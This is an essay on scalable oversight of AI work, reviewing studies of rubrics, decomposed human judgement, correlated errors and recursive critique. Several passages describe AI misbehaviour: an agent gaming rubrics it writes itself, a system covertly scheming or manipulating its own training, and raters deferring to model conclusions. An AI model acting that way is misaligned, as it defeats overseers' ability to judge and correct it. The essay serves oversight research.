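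They then trained the model to write better rubrics. For this they had the model attempt the same piece of work several times, and a checking program or an outside AI judge decided which attempts had succeeded. Whenever attempt $a$ succeeded and attempt $b$ failed, the rubric incurred a penalty unless it scored $a$ higher by at least a margin $\delta$:

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_a + s_b)$$

This training raised the success rate from 72.3% to 74.8% in the crafting environment and from 51.1% to 60.3% in the coordination environment. Lyu and colleagues conclude that an untrained model writes criteria that do not track success well.

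That conclusion is based on how well the agents did afterwards, not on an inspection of the criteria. The untrained rubrics were also no worse than those of Kimi, a far stronger model. When the small model applied both sets in the crafting environment, its own led to 72.3% success and Kimi's to 71.4%. So a more capable model does not necessarily write more useful criteria, at least for crafting. Fitting the rubric to each piece of work did make a clear difference. A single general rubric for every piece led to only 67.8% success, slightly below plain pass or fail.

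Lyu and colleagues did not reward the rubric writer for the agent's success on the task, because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, and the two could drift together towards high scores without any improvement. They tried an extra reward for rubrics that spread the scores widely, reasoning that a good rubric distinguishes between attempts, but success on the task fell to 65.8%. A rubric that ranks every failure above every success spreads the scores just as widely as one that ranks them correctly.

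The training that worked is a small version of Leike and colleagues' second suggestion, which was to judge a division by real outcomes. It requires a way to check which attempts succeeded. A program could do that for crafted items, and an AI judge did it in the coordination environment, but a company cannot try the same ten-year strategy eight times and count the successes. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on verified outcomes, and that an agent might game rubrics that it writes and applies itself. They also note that fixed rubrics saturate as the agent improves. Once an agent meets every criterion, better work no longer earns a higher score, and any remaining problems are ones the rubric does not cover.

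### Subquestions that lost the purpose

Lyu and colleagues had no human judges. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether smaller questions help people. They recruited over 420 members of the public and used GPT-5-mini as the assistant. For each item, the model wrote subtasks (almost nine on average), answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one, so the model, not a person, made the overall judgement.

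The researchers tried this on the items where the model was least confident. These are the numbers of correct answers on the 122 test items, worked out from the paper's percentages, with a majority vote deciding the answer of the people who worked alone:

| Kind of item | Items | People alone | With subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need web searches | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
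| Questions about long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report gains on the factual questions, the long texts and the expert questions. The gain on long texts provides little evidence about human judgement, because the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people and did equally well alone. The factual questions provide better evidence, because people answered almost half of the subtasks and the combination beat both the people and the model, though only by a couple of items.

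The striking result is on the 17 deception items, which come from three datasets. People working alone got 9 right, but with subtasks the number fell to zero. Guessing would probably have got some of these multiple-choice items right, so the final answers seem to have had little to do with the question.

Xu and colleagues explain that the model divided up the content of the conversations instead of the evaluation. If an assistant was giving advice about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening. None was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered every subtask correctly without contributing anything to the verdict.

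Seventeen items is a very small sample, and this explanation does not account for the fall from 6 to 1 on the science questions. Still, the deception items are closer than the factual ones to what a helper in recursive reward modeling has to do, because they require judging someone's conduct rather than answering a question. The failure is also evidence against a specific version of the method, in which a model writes the questions and nobody criticises its list. A human expert writing the questions for a deception check would be very unlikely to leave out one about deception.

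### What happened when researchers kept the purpose in view

Shi and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Xu's, changed the procedure to prevent this. The model first states the overall objective and must explain how each subtask relates to it. When the model is confident in its answer to a subtask, it shows the answer as a suggestion that people can edit. People answer the remaining subtasks themselves. The model then either splits the unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response for the person to review. The team calls this iterative subtask delegation.

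They tested it on a much larger scale, with 3,957 items from eight datasets covering facts, reasoning, bias, people's preferences between two replies, unsafe actions by AI agents, and deception. Gemini 3 Flash assisted with the subtasks. This time accuracy on deception did not collapse. One of the deception datasets was SHADE-Arena, a set of records of AI agents at work that Xu and colleagues also used. On its held-out items, groups of three raters were right about 61% of the time without help and 72% with subtasks. On another deception dataset, Liars' Bench, their accuracy went from 46.9% to 48.0%. The clearer instructions may explain why accuracy did not collapse, but the model was also different.

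Subtasks raised overall accuracy by only two percentage points, because losses on some items offset most of the gain on others. On the items that Gemini got right when working alone, the groups with subtasks were 11.5 points more accurate than the unaided groups, which amounts to roughly 290 more correct answers. On the items that Gemini got wrong, they were about 14 points less accurate, or roughly 210 fewer correct answers.

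Those 210 matter most for recursive reward modeling. If the main agent and its helpers are copies of one model, they will often share blind spots. A judge who catches fewer of their shared mistakes will reward those mistakes more often, even if the judge's overall accuracy has gone up.

The simplest explanation is that people adopted the model's answers. On CulturalBench, the largest of the eight datasets, 96% of the subtasks came with an answer filled in, and in 86.5% of the sessions every subtask did. Shi and colleagues write that raters mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of supplying missing ones. On two datasets, SHADE-Arena and a set about bias, the assisted groups had the same accuracy on held-out items as Gemini. Their accuracy on the bias items had risen from 37.9% to 72.4% to match Gemini's, though equal accuracy does not prove that they gave the same answers.

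Shi and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions can steer a judge. Raters had to choose between two replies to someone who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. Reply A engaged with the worry and ended with a question, while reply B opened with generic reassurance. All three unaided raters chose A, as had the person in the original conversation. The model's subtasks included deciding which reply gave the more empathetic validation and which was better overall, and it chose B for both. Another subtask found that both replies used the same template text, which might have counted against B's extra reassurance, but the model didn't use this finding in its final answer. All three assisted raters chose B. According to Shi and colleagues, the whole process looked like deliberation, but each step restated the model's own preference.

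Matters of taste are an awkward test because the dataset leaves out earlier parts of the conversation that the original person had seen. Another example had a definite answer, the name of a Danish film director, which Gemini got right when working alone. The subtasks showed raters a chain of smaller questions about birth years, some with answers filled in, but not the director's name. Each of the three raters built on a different one of these and arrived at a different wrong director. For one rater, the right name appeared in the first round but not the second. Dividing a question can therefore also lose a correct judgement that the model would have reached otherwise.

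These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have contained different kinds of people. An item counts as "wrong" if Gemini missed it in a separate test. Gemini could search the web on two of the datasets in that test, but the assistant could not search at all, so raters did not always see the wrong answer in question. An early version of the analysis also discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers on CulturalBench because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset until the team corrected it.

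Accuracy fell on the items the model got wrong by much more than it rose overall. The team saw a similar fall when another model, Claude Sonnet, offered raters several candidate answers. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Both forms of help showed raters the model's conclusions, and Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence instead. They cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. The helper in the chip example could report evidence (the temperatures it expects at full load) or a conclusion (that the chip runs cool enough).

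## Combining partial judgements into a verdict on the whole

Once the helpers have reported, someone has to combine their findings into one verdict. In the fantasy novel example, the user has notes on plot, spelling, characters and prose, and must decide how good the book is. Leike and colleagues leave this step almost entirely to the user. A sceptic might object that a novel's quality is holistic, so no set of reports can add up to a judgement of it. "Holistic" can mean at least four things, and only one of them is a problem both for judging the parts separately and for judging the whole with help.

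### Four meanings of "holistic"

The value of one part may depend on the others. A slow first chapter is a fault in many novels, but in some it makes the ending work, and a helper who reads only that chapter cannot tell which is the case. A separable judgement, which gives each part its own score, fails when parts interact like this, but assisted overall judgement can still work if the judge sees the parts together.

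Judges may also recognise quality without being able to list their criteria. An editor, for example, may know that a manuscript works but be unable to say why. The editor can still read the manuscript and decide, but separable judgement fails here because no one can write a question about a criterion they cannot state. Ordinary reward modeling suits this kind of quality well. Leike and colleagues note that some of what users want may have no crisp definition, so a model has to learn it from feedback.

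People sometimes call a work holistic when it is just too long to hold in mind. By chapter fifty of a fantasy epic, most readers have forgotten much of chapter two. Length alone doesn't prevent either form of judgement. Helpers can check the spelling chapter by chapter and add up the errors, however long the book is. A long work whose parts interact is harder to judge, because a judge who works from a plot summary sees only the connections included in the summary.

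Finally, people may be unable to judge the whole reliably, even after reading every page. Predicting which of this year's novels people will still read in a century is probably like this. Assisted overall judgement ends with a person judging the whole, so it fails here unless the helpers' findings make that person reliable. Separable judgement usually fails too, because nobody has trustworthy verdicts for choosing or testing the combining rule. The exception is a task whose definition supplies the rule, such as checking a round trip through 10,000 towns leg by leg.

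### Parts that have to match

Suppose the main agent makes two choices when it writes its novel. The narrator is either a soldier or a court poet, and the prose is either plain or ornate. Plain prose suits the soldier and ornate prose suits the poet, and in this simplified case the book is worth 1 if the two match and 0 if they clash:

| | Plain prose | Ornate prose |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier narrates | 1 | 0 |
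| Poet narrates | 0 | 1 |

One helper scores the narrator and another scores the prose, and neither sees the other's part. If the agent produces all four combinations equally often, half the books with plain prose are good, and so are half the books with ornate prose. The same is true for each of the two narrators. The most accurate score for either part is therefore always ½, so the judge can't use the scores to tell a good book from a bad one.

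Cleverer scoring cannot rescue a sum. Let $n_S$ and $n_P$ be the scores for the soldier and the poet, and $p$ and $o$ the scores for plain and ornate prose. To rank the good books above the bad ones, the sum has to satisfy both of these:

$$n_S + p > n_S + o \qquad \text{and} \qquad n_P + o > n_P + p$$

The first requires $p > o$ and the second requires $o > p$. Weights don't help either, since they only rescale the same numbers.

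Asking whether the prose suits the narrator is enough to check that the two match. Alternatively, the helpers could report which choice the agent made, instead of how good it is, and a fixed rule could compare the two reports. Separable judgement can therefore handle an interaction if someone knows in advance that the two parts have to match, and either asks whether they do or builds the requirement into the rule.

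The number of possible relations between parts grows quickly as parts are added. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a novel with 40 chapters has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Checking the pairs is not always enough. Suppose that in chapter 5 the heroine leaves the capital on the 4th of the month, in chapter 12 a guide says that the ride to the coast takes at least ten days, and in chapter 30 she reaches the coast on the 8th of the same month. Any two of these facts could be true together, but not all three.

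A critic can spare the judge most of this work by finding the contradiction and quoting the three sentences, so that the judge has only those to compare. The contradiction spans 25 chapters, but it counts as a local flaw because a critic can state it completely in one objection. A critic can raise the same kind of objection to business choices that succeed only together and to components that do not fit each other.

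Merits are harder to assess than flaws. If a minor image gathers meaning over forty chapters, a critic has no clash to report. A helper could list the pages where the image returns, and the judge could confirm that it does, but the list may not show whether the image moves someone reading the story.

### What happens when people grade by criteria

University teachers face the same choice when they mark essays. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, compares analytic and holistic grading. In analytic grading, a separable judgement, the marker scores each item on a preset list and usually combines the scores with a formula. In holistic grading, the marker judges the whole essay and then gives reasons. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many essays different grades even if the markers made no mistakes.

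He describes work that markers consider brilliant although it does not excel on every criterion, and work that does well on every criterion but seems mediocre. Markers often respond by adjusting the criterion scores until the formula produces the grade they already think is right. They can only sometimes name the quality missing from the list of criteria.

Sadler gives several reasons for the mismatch. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he had once gathered more than 50 from such lists, so any one list omits most of them. Some criteria may be impossible to put into words, even in principle. Criteria also interact. Six of them form 15 pairs and over 40 larger groups, and the typical scheme accounts for none of these. Finally, adding up scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so an essay that barely addresses the question can still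 earn marks for its presentation. Markers may instead be using a conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum on every criterion, or a disjunctive rule, which requires reaching the threshold on only one.

The complaint about compensation applies to sums, not to separable judgement in general, because conjunctive and disjunctive rules are also fixed functions of the scores. Designers can deal with at least some interactions between criteria by asking about them. The main obstacle is criteria that nobody can state. Sadler relies on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge and on conversations Sadler himself had with academics to support the existence of such criteria, and he doesn't estimate how often these criteria decide a grade.

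He does offer a test that designers of AI evaluations could use. The designer looks for an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, and for a poor work that does well on all of them. If nobody can find or create either kind, the list covers enough. A main agent that trains against the list is in effect always searching for the second kind, because a poor output with high marks earns it as much reward as a good one.

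Sadler does not claim that traditional holistic grading is reliable. Research going back to the 1920s shows that markers become harsher or more lenient as they work through a pile, mark a middling essay down after several excellent ones, and let their opinion of the student affect the grade. He accepts that the faults of preset criteria do not by themselves justify holistic grading. He also reports that simple formulas have matched or beaten expert judges in some fields, while experts consistently did better in others. In some cases, the formulas performed almost as well when researchers replaced the fitted weights with equal or random ones.

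He thinks we can learn little about grading from this research, because there is no independent outcome to check a grade against. But that also means nobody can show that the holistic grade is closer to the truth. He prefers holistic judgement because it can take more into account, but going by his own list of biases, that includes more irrelevant factors as well as more relevant ones.

*Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) found that raters agreed more closely when they scored presentations on separate criteria than when they gave one overall rating. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, had refused to switch to separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material, and the study was designed to provide that comparison.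 At sessions of a scientific convention, participants either gave each presentation one overall rating or rated it on five criteria. Raters using the criteria agreed more closely in four of the six sessions, significantly so in three, and the difference across all six together was also significant. In a second study, on posters, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

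Greater agreement does not show that the criterion ratings were more accurate, because raters may all overlook the same flaw. Some of the agreement may also come from adding up the scores. Sadler points out that many different sets of scores produce a middling total, so two markers can disagree about the separate criteria and still arrive at similar grades. The results are compatible with this explanation, since the criterion ratings varied less than the overall ones in 35 of the 43 sessions that Arkes and colleagues compared. A reward model learns more easily from consistent feedback, but it also learns any error that the judges consistently make.

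### How far a formula reproduces a panel's verdict

NIH later collected both kinds of score on the same applications. From fiscal year 2010, its reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. When a panel discussed an application, each reviewer also scored its overall impact. Reviewers gave this overall score themselves, so it is close to an assisted overall judgement.

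Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed 123,707 NIH applications from fiscal years 2010 to 2013, of which panels had discussed 71,651. They fitted a formula that predicts the overall score, which runs from 10 (best) to 90, from the criterion scores. A one-point improvement in the approach score went with a 7.6-point improvement in the overall score. The figure was 3.4 for significance, 1.4 for innovation and 1.0 for investigators, while environment made almost no difference. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* found a similar pattern in a smaller NIH programme, where the research plan was most closely related to the overall score and the environment least.

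The formula accounted for 74.8% of the variation in overall scores. It included one interaction, between approach and significance, because applications that did well on both received better overall scores than predicted from the two separate effects. One would expect this if a sound method is worth more when the question is important. The interaction was small. If the formula measures each score from its average, as its constant term suggests, an application one point better than average on both gained about 0.8 points beyond the 11 predicted from the separate effects.

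A weighted sum therefore comes fairly close to what these panels decided, though it typically missed by six or seven points. When Eblen and colleagues used the criterion scores to predict funding, they correctly identified 94.7% of unfunded applications but only 66% of funded ones. Funding also depends on each institute's priorities and budget, so some of these errors don't concern quality. The unexplained quarter of the variation may not be holistic insight either, because panels gave their final scores after a discussion, which may have changed some minds about the criteria themselves.

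The close fit may also make the judgement look more separable than it was. If a reviewer first decides that an application is excellent and then fills in the criterion scores to match, as Sadler's markers did, the scores will predict the verdict without having led to it. Correlations between the five scores were fairly strong, ranging from 0.55 to 0.75. This could be because reviewers worked backwards from an overall impression, or because strong research teams are good at most things.

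### Adding up a rubric or judging with it in hand

Work on training language models provides a more direct comparison. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, and had a stronger model write a separate rubric for each question. They turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion $j$, which gives $c_j = 1$ or $c_j = 0$, and the reward is a weighted average:

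$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In implicit aggregation, the judge model reads the answer and the whole rubric, then gives a single score from 1 to 10. This resembles assisted overall judgement, except that the judge receives a list of questions instead of helpers' findings. Explicit aggregation is a separable judgement.

The implicit version gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

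One of their own rubrics can illustrate the problem. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer works out a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents and then recommends a cautious first dose of about 150. Imagine two answers. Answer A explains everything well but recommends 600, four times the reference dose, while answer B gives the right dose with a brief explanation. With the weights from the experiments, they score as follows:

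| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Does not ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
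| Score | | 81% | 68% |

The dangerous answer therefore gets the higher score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 follow-up, calls this weakness compensation, because an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. The paper keeps the criteria fixed and compares other ways of combining them, such as requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group or scoring the whole checklist at once. A rule that gives zero to any answer without the right dose would put B ahead and would still be a separable judgement. Adding or averaging the scores remains the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), although nonlinear rules are also common.

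Gunjal and colleagues also measured how much the smaller questions help a judge that scores the whole answer. They trained models on part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from it. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge gave overall scores without a rubric, and 32.0% when the judge had one. It scored 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric based on the reference answer. In both comparisons the judge still scored the whole answer, and the criteria made its scores more useful for training.

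This is encouraging for assisted overall judgement, with some reservations. HealthBench marks answers against criteria, which may favour models trained on criteria. The judge was an AI model reading a short answer, whereas a person judging a long novel cannot take in the whole work the same way. The best rubrics also depended on a reference answer, but recursive reward modeling is meant for work where nobody has one.

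### Ten studies that share an assumption

In the example of the soldier and the poet, the value of one part depended on another. The errors in partial judgements can also depend on each other, and then the verdict on the whole can be badly wrong even when each judgement is reasonable.

Suppose ten studies support the same conclusion. Each rests on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and a study whose assumption is false will support the conclusion whether or not it is true. If the ten assumptions are unrelated, the chance that all ten studies mislead is

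$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or one in ten trillion. If all ten studies rest on the same assumption, the chance is 0.05, or one in twenty.

The gap stays enormous if the studies can also go wrong individually. Give each one a further 10% chance of a mistake of its own. A single study then misleads with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.145$. Someone who treats the ten as independent will calculate

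$$0.145^{10} \approx 4 \times 10^{-9},$$

about one in 240 million. The true figure is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

More studies of the same kind would make the first number smaller, but the true figure can never fall below 5%. Each study really does have a 14.5% chance of misleading, so the mistake is in the rule that combines the judgements. The assessment of a novel could go wrong in the same way if ten helpers each assessed one chapter and all relied on the same faulty plot summary.

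Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see this as a major obstacle to having AI systems do AI safety research (*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). They imagine a programme in which people and AI agents assess each new AI system before its release and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. In their example, an agent has written ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming, but all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. An assessment that treats the papers as independent will make scheming look far less likely than it is.

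They identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases. Research papers share assumptions, techniques and concepts. Some overlaps are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown, and the correlations can change suddenly. For example, if the new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that excluded this possibility fails at once.

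Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, someone could toss two fair coins and record how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten studies could therefore show no correlation and still miss a dependence among three of them.

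Leike and colleagues wondered whether ensembles, in which several agents judge the same thing, might keep the helpers' mistakes from growing. An ensemble works well against mistakes that its members make independently. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing supervision methods, including recursive reward modeling, have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilities with correlated errors. Most of these methods recombine results in a simple way. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so the claim holds if every step holds. A safety assessment, however, has to weigh many uncertain findings whose errors may be correlated.

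The objection is strongest against separable judgement, because someone who fixes the rule before seeing the evidence has to know in advance which findings could fail together. In assisted overall judgement, a person combines the findings and might notice what the studies share. A helper could also ask what all ten studies take for granted, but that only works for assumptions that somebody thinks to name. Bowkis and colleagues count combining correlated evidence among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed, so leaving it to a person does not solve the problem.

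Bowkis and colleagues suggest several research directions for making progress. Specialists in safety assessment have proposed Bayesian belief networks, which map how uncertain claims depend on one another. A smaller body of evidence would have simpler correlations, but if an agent selects the key papers, people have to trust its selection. Agents could instead write a few new studies that condense the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would test these studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

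### When the smaller questions also need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues' second objection is that dividing a hard judgement may produce smaller questions that are still matters of judgement, which is a problem even before the answers are combined. For example, part of a safety assessment might be to decide how much an experiment run on a different model reveals about the new system. Overrating the experiment can invalidate every assessment that cites it. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing about some of them.

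They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and they distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those that people judge badly. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy, since people get it right without being able to say how. They also regard writing as a fuzzy task on which people give reliable feedback. On this view, unreliable judges are a much bigger problem than unstated criteria. A fantasy novel would be comparatively easy to judge, apart from its length, while it would be very hard to assess whether an AI system is safe.

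Training on human approval makes unreliable judgement more dangerous, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that people would not make, produce too much research for careful review, and rely on arguments that nobody can follow. Other sciences have often corrected errors of judgement by trying again, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

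Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless accept that dividing a judgement is useful if people find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question how often this holds in safety research.

It may not be enough for the parts to be easier to judge than the whole, because they have to be easier by a sufficient margin. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time when judging the whole directly, and 95% of the time when judging each of ten parts. If one wrong answer is enough to spoil the verdict and the errors are independent, the combined verdict is right only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. To beat the direct judgement, the person would have to be right about each part more than 96.5% of the time. The required accuracy is lower if the judge can tolerate a few wrong answers, which is one advantage of looking at the whole again after reading the reports on the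 parts.

Researchers could measure this margin on tasks that experts judge well and other people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing supervision methods on such tasks, with non-experts as the judges and the experts' verdicts as the standard. They also suggest using completed research projects whose results are too recent for the AI agents to have learned in training.

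## Training the helpers and reaching questions a person can answer

Helpers also learn through reward modeling, so someone has to score their reports. If nobody can tell a good report from a bad one, helpers learn to write reports that merely look good, and the judge they assist relies on those reports. The judging of each helper's reports must therefore be divided too, down to judgements that people can make unaided.

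### Where the division has to stop

When a helper summarises the plot of a fantasy novel, someone who has not read the book cannot score the summary, because a fluent false summary reads as well as a true one. A second helper could find the passage that supports each sentence. The person would then make a leaf judgement by reading one sentence and one passage and saying whether the two agree. These judgements do not show whether the summary leaves out anything important, so that needs a separate question and perhaps another helper.

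Leike guessed in the Future of Life Institute interview that many tasks would need three to five levels, but he did not work through a task to that depth.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike accepts using a reward model to fill in the leaf judgements people skip, as long as people judge a random sample of the same kind of work. He is much more wary of trusting a model on kinds of work that nobody has checked, which he calls "flying blind". He wants people to be able to check any hard case from the bottom up, first judging each piece of assistance separately and then using it to judge the level above.

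Some tasks may not reduce to questions a person can answer. Leike's example in the interview was an agent that writes a book of moral philosophy. He could judge how novel and interesting the book was and whether it made intuitive sense, but none of these judgements would establish whether its moral claims were right. Progress in moral philosophy would mean changing his own values in the right direction, and he did not know how to evaluate that. He concluded that recursive reward modeling is probably a poor fit for questions this hard to ground in facts.

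### How errors build up

Suppose the division does end well. A verdict depends on five questions, each of which splits into five leaf judgements, and people get each of these 25 judgements right 95% of the time. If the verdict needs all of them and the errors are independent, the chance that everything is right is

$$0.95^{25} \approx 28\%.$$

Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer helps a great deal. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

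$$0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 \approx 99.3\%, \qquad 0.993^{25} \approx 83\%.$$

This works only if the three people make different mistakes. If they always make the same ones, the figure goes back to 28%. In an intermediate case, all three get the answer wrong together 2% of the time, and separate mistakes raise each person's error rate to 5%. The chance that all 25 majority answers are right is then about 56%, and adding voters cannot raise it above $0.98^{25} \approx 60\%$.

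These figures are pessimistic in one way, since many verdicts would still be correct if a few leaf answers were wrong. A reward model trained on thousands of judgements can also average out random mistakes, though not consistent ones.

Errors can also grow from one level of helpers to the next. As a simple model, let $e_k$ be the error rate of the helpers at level $k$. Each level adds some fresh errors $b$ and inherits others from the level below, multiplied by a factor $c$:

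$$e_k = b + c\,e_{k-1}$$

If each level adds 2% of its own, the error rates are:

| Inherited errors | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve at each level ($c = 0.5$) | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Pass on unchanged ($c = 1$) | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Grow by half ($c = 1.5$) | 2% | 9.5% | 26% |

In the first row, the error rate never exceeds $b/(1-c) = 4\%$, no matter how many levels there are. In the second row, it keeps rising, but slowly enough that five levels might still be usable.

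Leike and colleagues leave open which of these cases is realistic. Besides ensembles, they suggest training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They argue that if errors stay bounded and reward modeling produces well-behaved agents at each step, the whole hierarchy is well behaved. This resembles mathematical induction, in which the first case holds and each case guarantees the next. Unlike ordinary induction, training would probably lose something at each step, so the argument depends on errors staying bounded.

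Leike said in the interview that his team had not done much work on this. He thought a chess experiment could show how well an agent learns when people sometimes mislabel positions, but added that researchers could study the effect of such errors without building the recursion.

### Whether a criticism is easier to judge than the work

Errors are more likely to shrink if judging becomes easier at each step down. Leike was somewhat encouraged by the 2022 experiment with model-written criticisms, which he ran with Saunders and other colleagues. But in his essay on alignment, he also gives two less encouraging explanations for how much the criticisms helped: the human raters may not have been very careful, and even a weak model may be good at noticing random flaws.

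The same team measured whether models recognised flaws that they did not mention when asked for criticism. The gap between recognising and mentioning flaws was small, which suggests that the models mentioned most of the flaws they recognised, but it did not shrink in larger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports another result from that work, that larger models were better critics but their own outputs were harder to criticise. A more capable helper may therefore still fall behind an equally capable main agent.

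Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether it is easier to criticise a criticism than an answer. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question alone. Others saw two of these answers with the reasoning behind them, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people saw the two answers and two criticisms of them, and gave their own answer.

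Each level takes more work than the one before, so Wen and colleagues also calculated how well a majority vote among first-level critics would do with roughly the same total effort as one second-level critic. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Alone | Critics of answers | Critics of criticisms | Vote among critics of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
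| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises from left to right across the first three columns in every set. But the advantage over the vote is only zero to four percentage points, and one question accounts for 1.6 points. Most of the improvement could therefore come from having several people look at the same question. There is some better evidence that the work became easier. On the Chinese questions, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for people working alone to 13.9 for critics of answers and 10.3 for critics of criticisms.

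Wen and colleagues then replaced the human answers and criticisms with those of two AI models, using harder questions on which the models did better than the people. Seeing the models' answers helped people a lot. On the mathematics questions, they were right 43.8% of the time alone and 68.8% of the time when they criticised the larger model's answers. Further levels of criticism helped less. Accuracy rose to 70.3% when people read that model's criticisms, then fell to 65.6% with another level of criticism. This last step lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

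In ten of twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they had just judged. This is encouraging for assisted overall judgement, but the experiment measured how often people answered the original question correctly. A person training a critic has to judge the criticisms themselves, and the experiment did not measure how well people did that.

When models did all the judging, extra levels usually brought little or no improvement, because critics tended to defer to mistakes that the others agreed on. When both answers given to Gemma 2 9B were wrong, it still found the right answer 13.6% of the time as a first-level critic, but only 2.7% of the time as a third-level critic. Qwen2.5 14B did so less than 2% of the time at every level. These are small models from 2024 with no special training as critics, but the pattern is what the arithmetic of shared errors would predict.

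Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model answer programming and logic problems, and a weaker model judge whether the answers were correct. The judge was given the stronger model's defence of its answer, either alone or with a critic's argument. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

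In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also did much less checking themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as evidence in itself instead of a claim to verify. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect on the judges, so most of the benefit came from a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that all the problems they used have answers a program can check.

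### A verifier that checks the verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came closer to the training that recursive reward modeling proposes, because they trained one judge to check another. They wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs. Rewarding correct final answers was not enough, because a flawed argument can reach the right answer and many proof problems have no numerical answer to check. They therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 0, ½ or 1.

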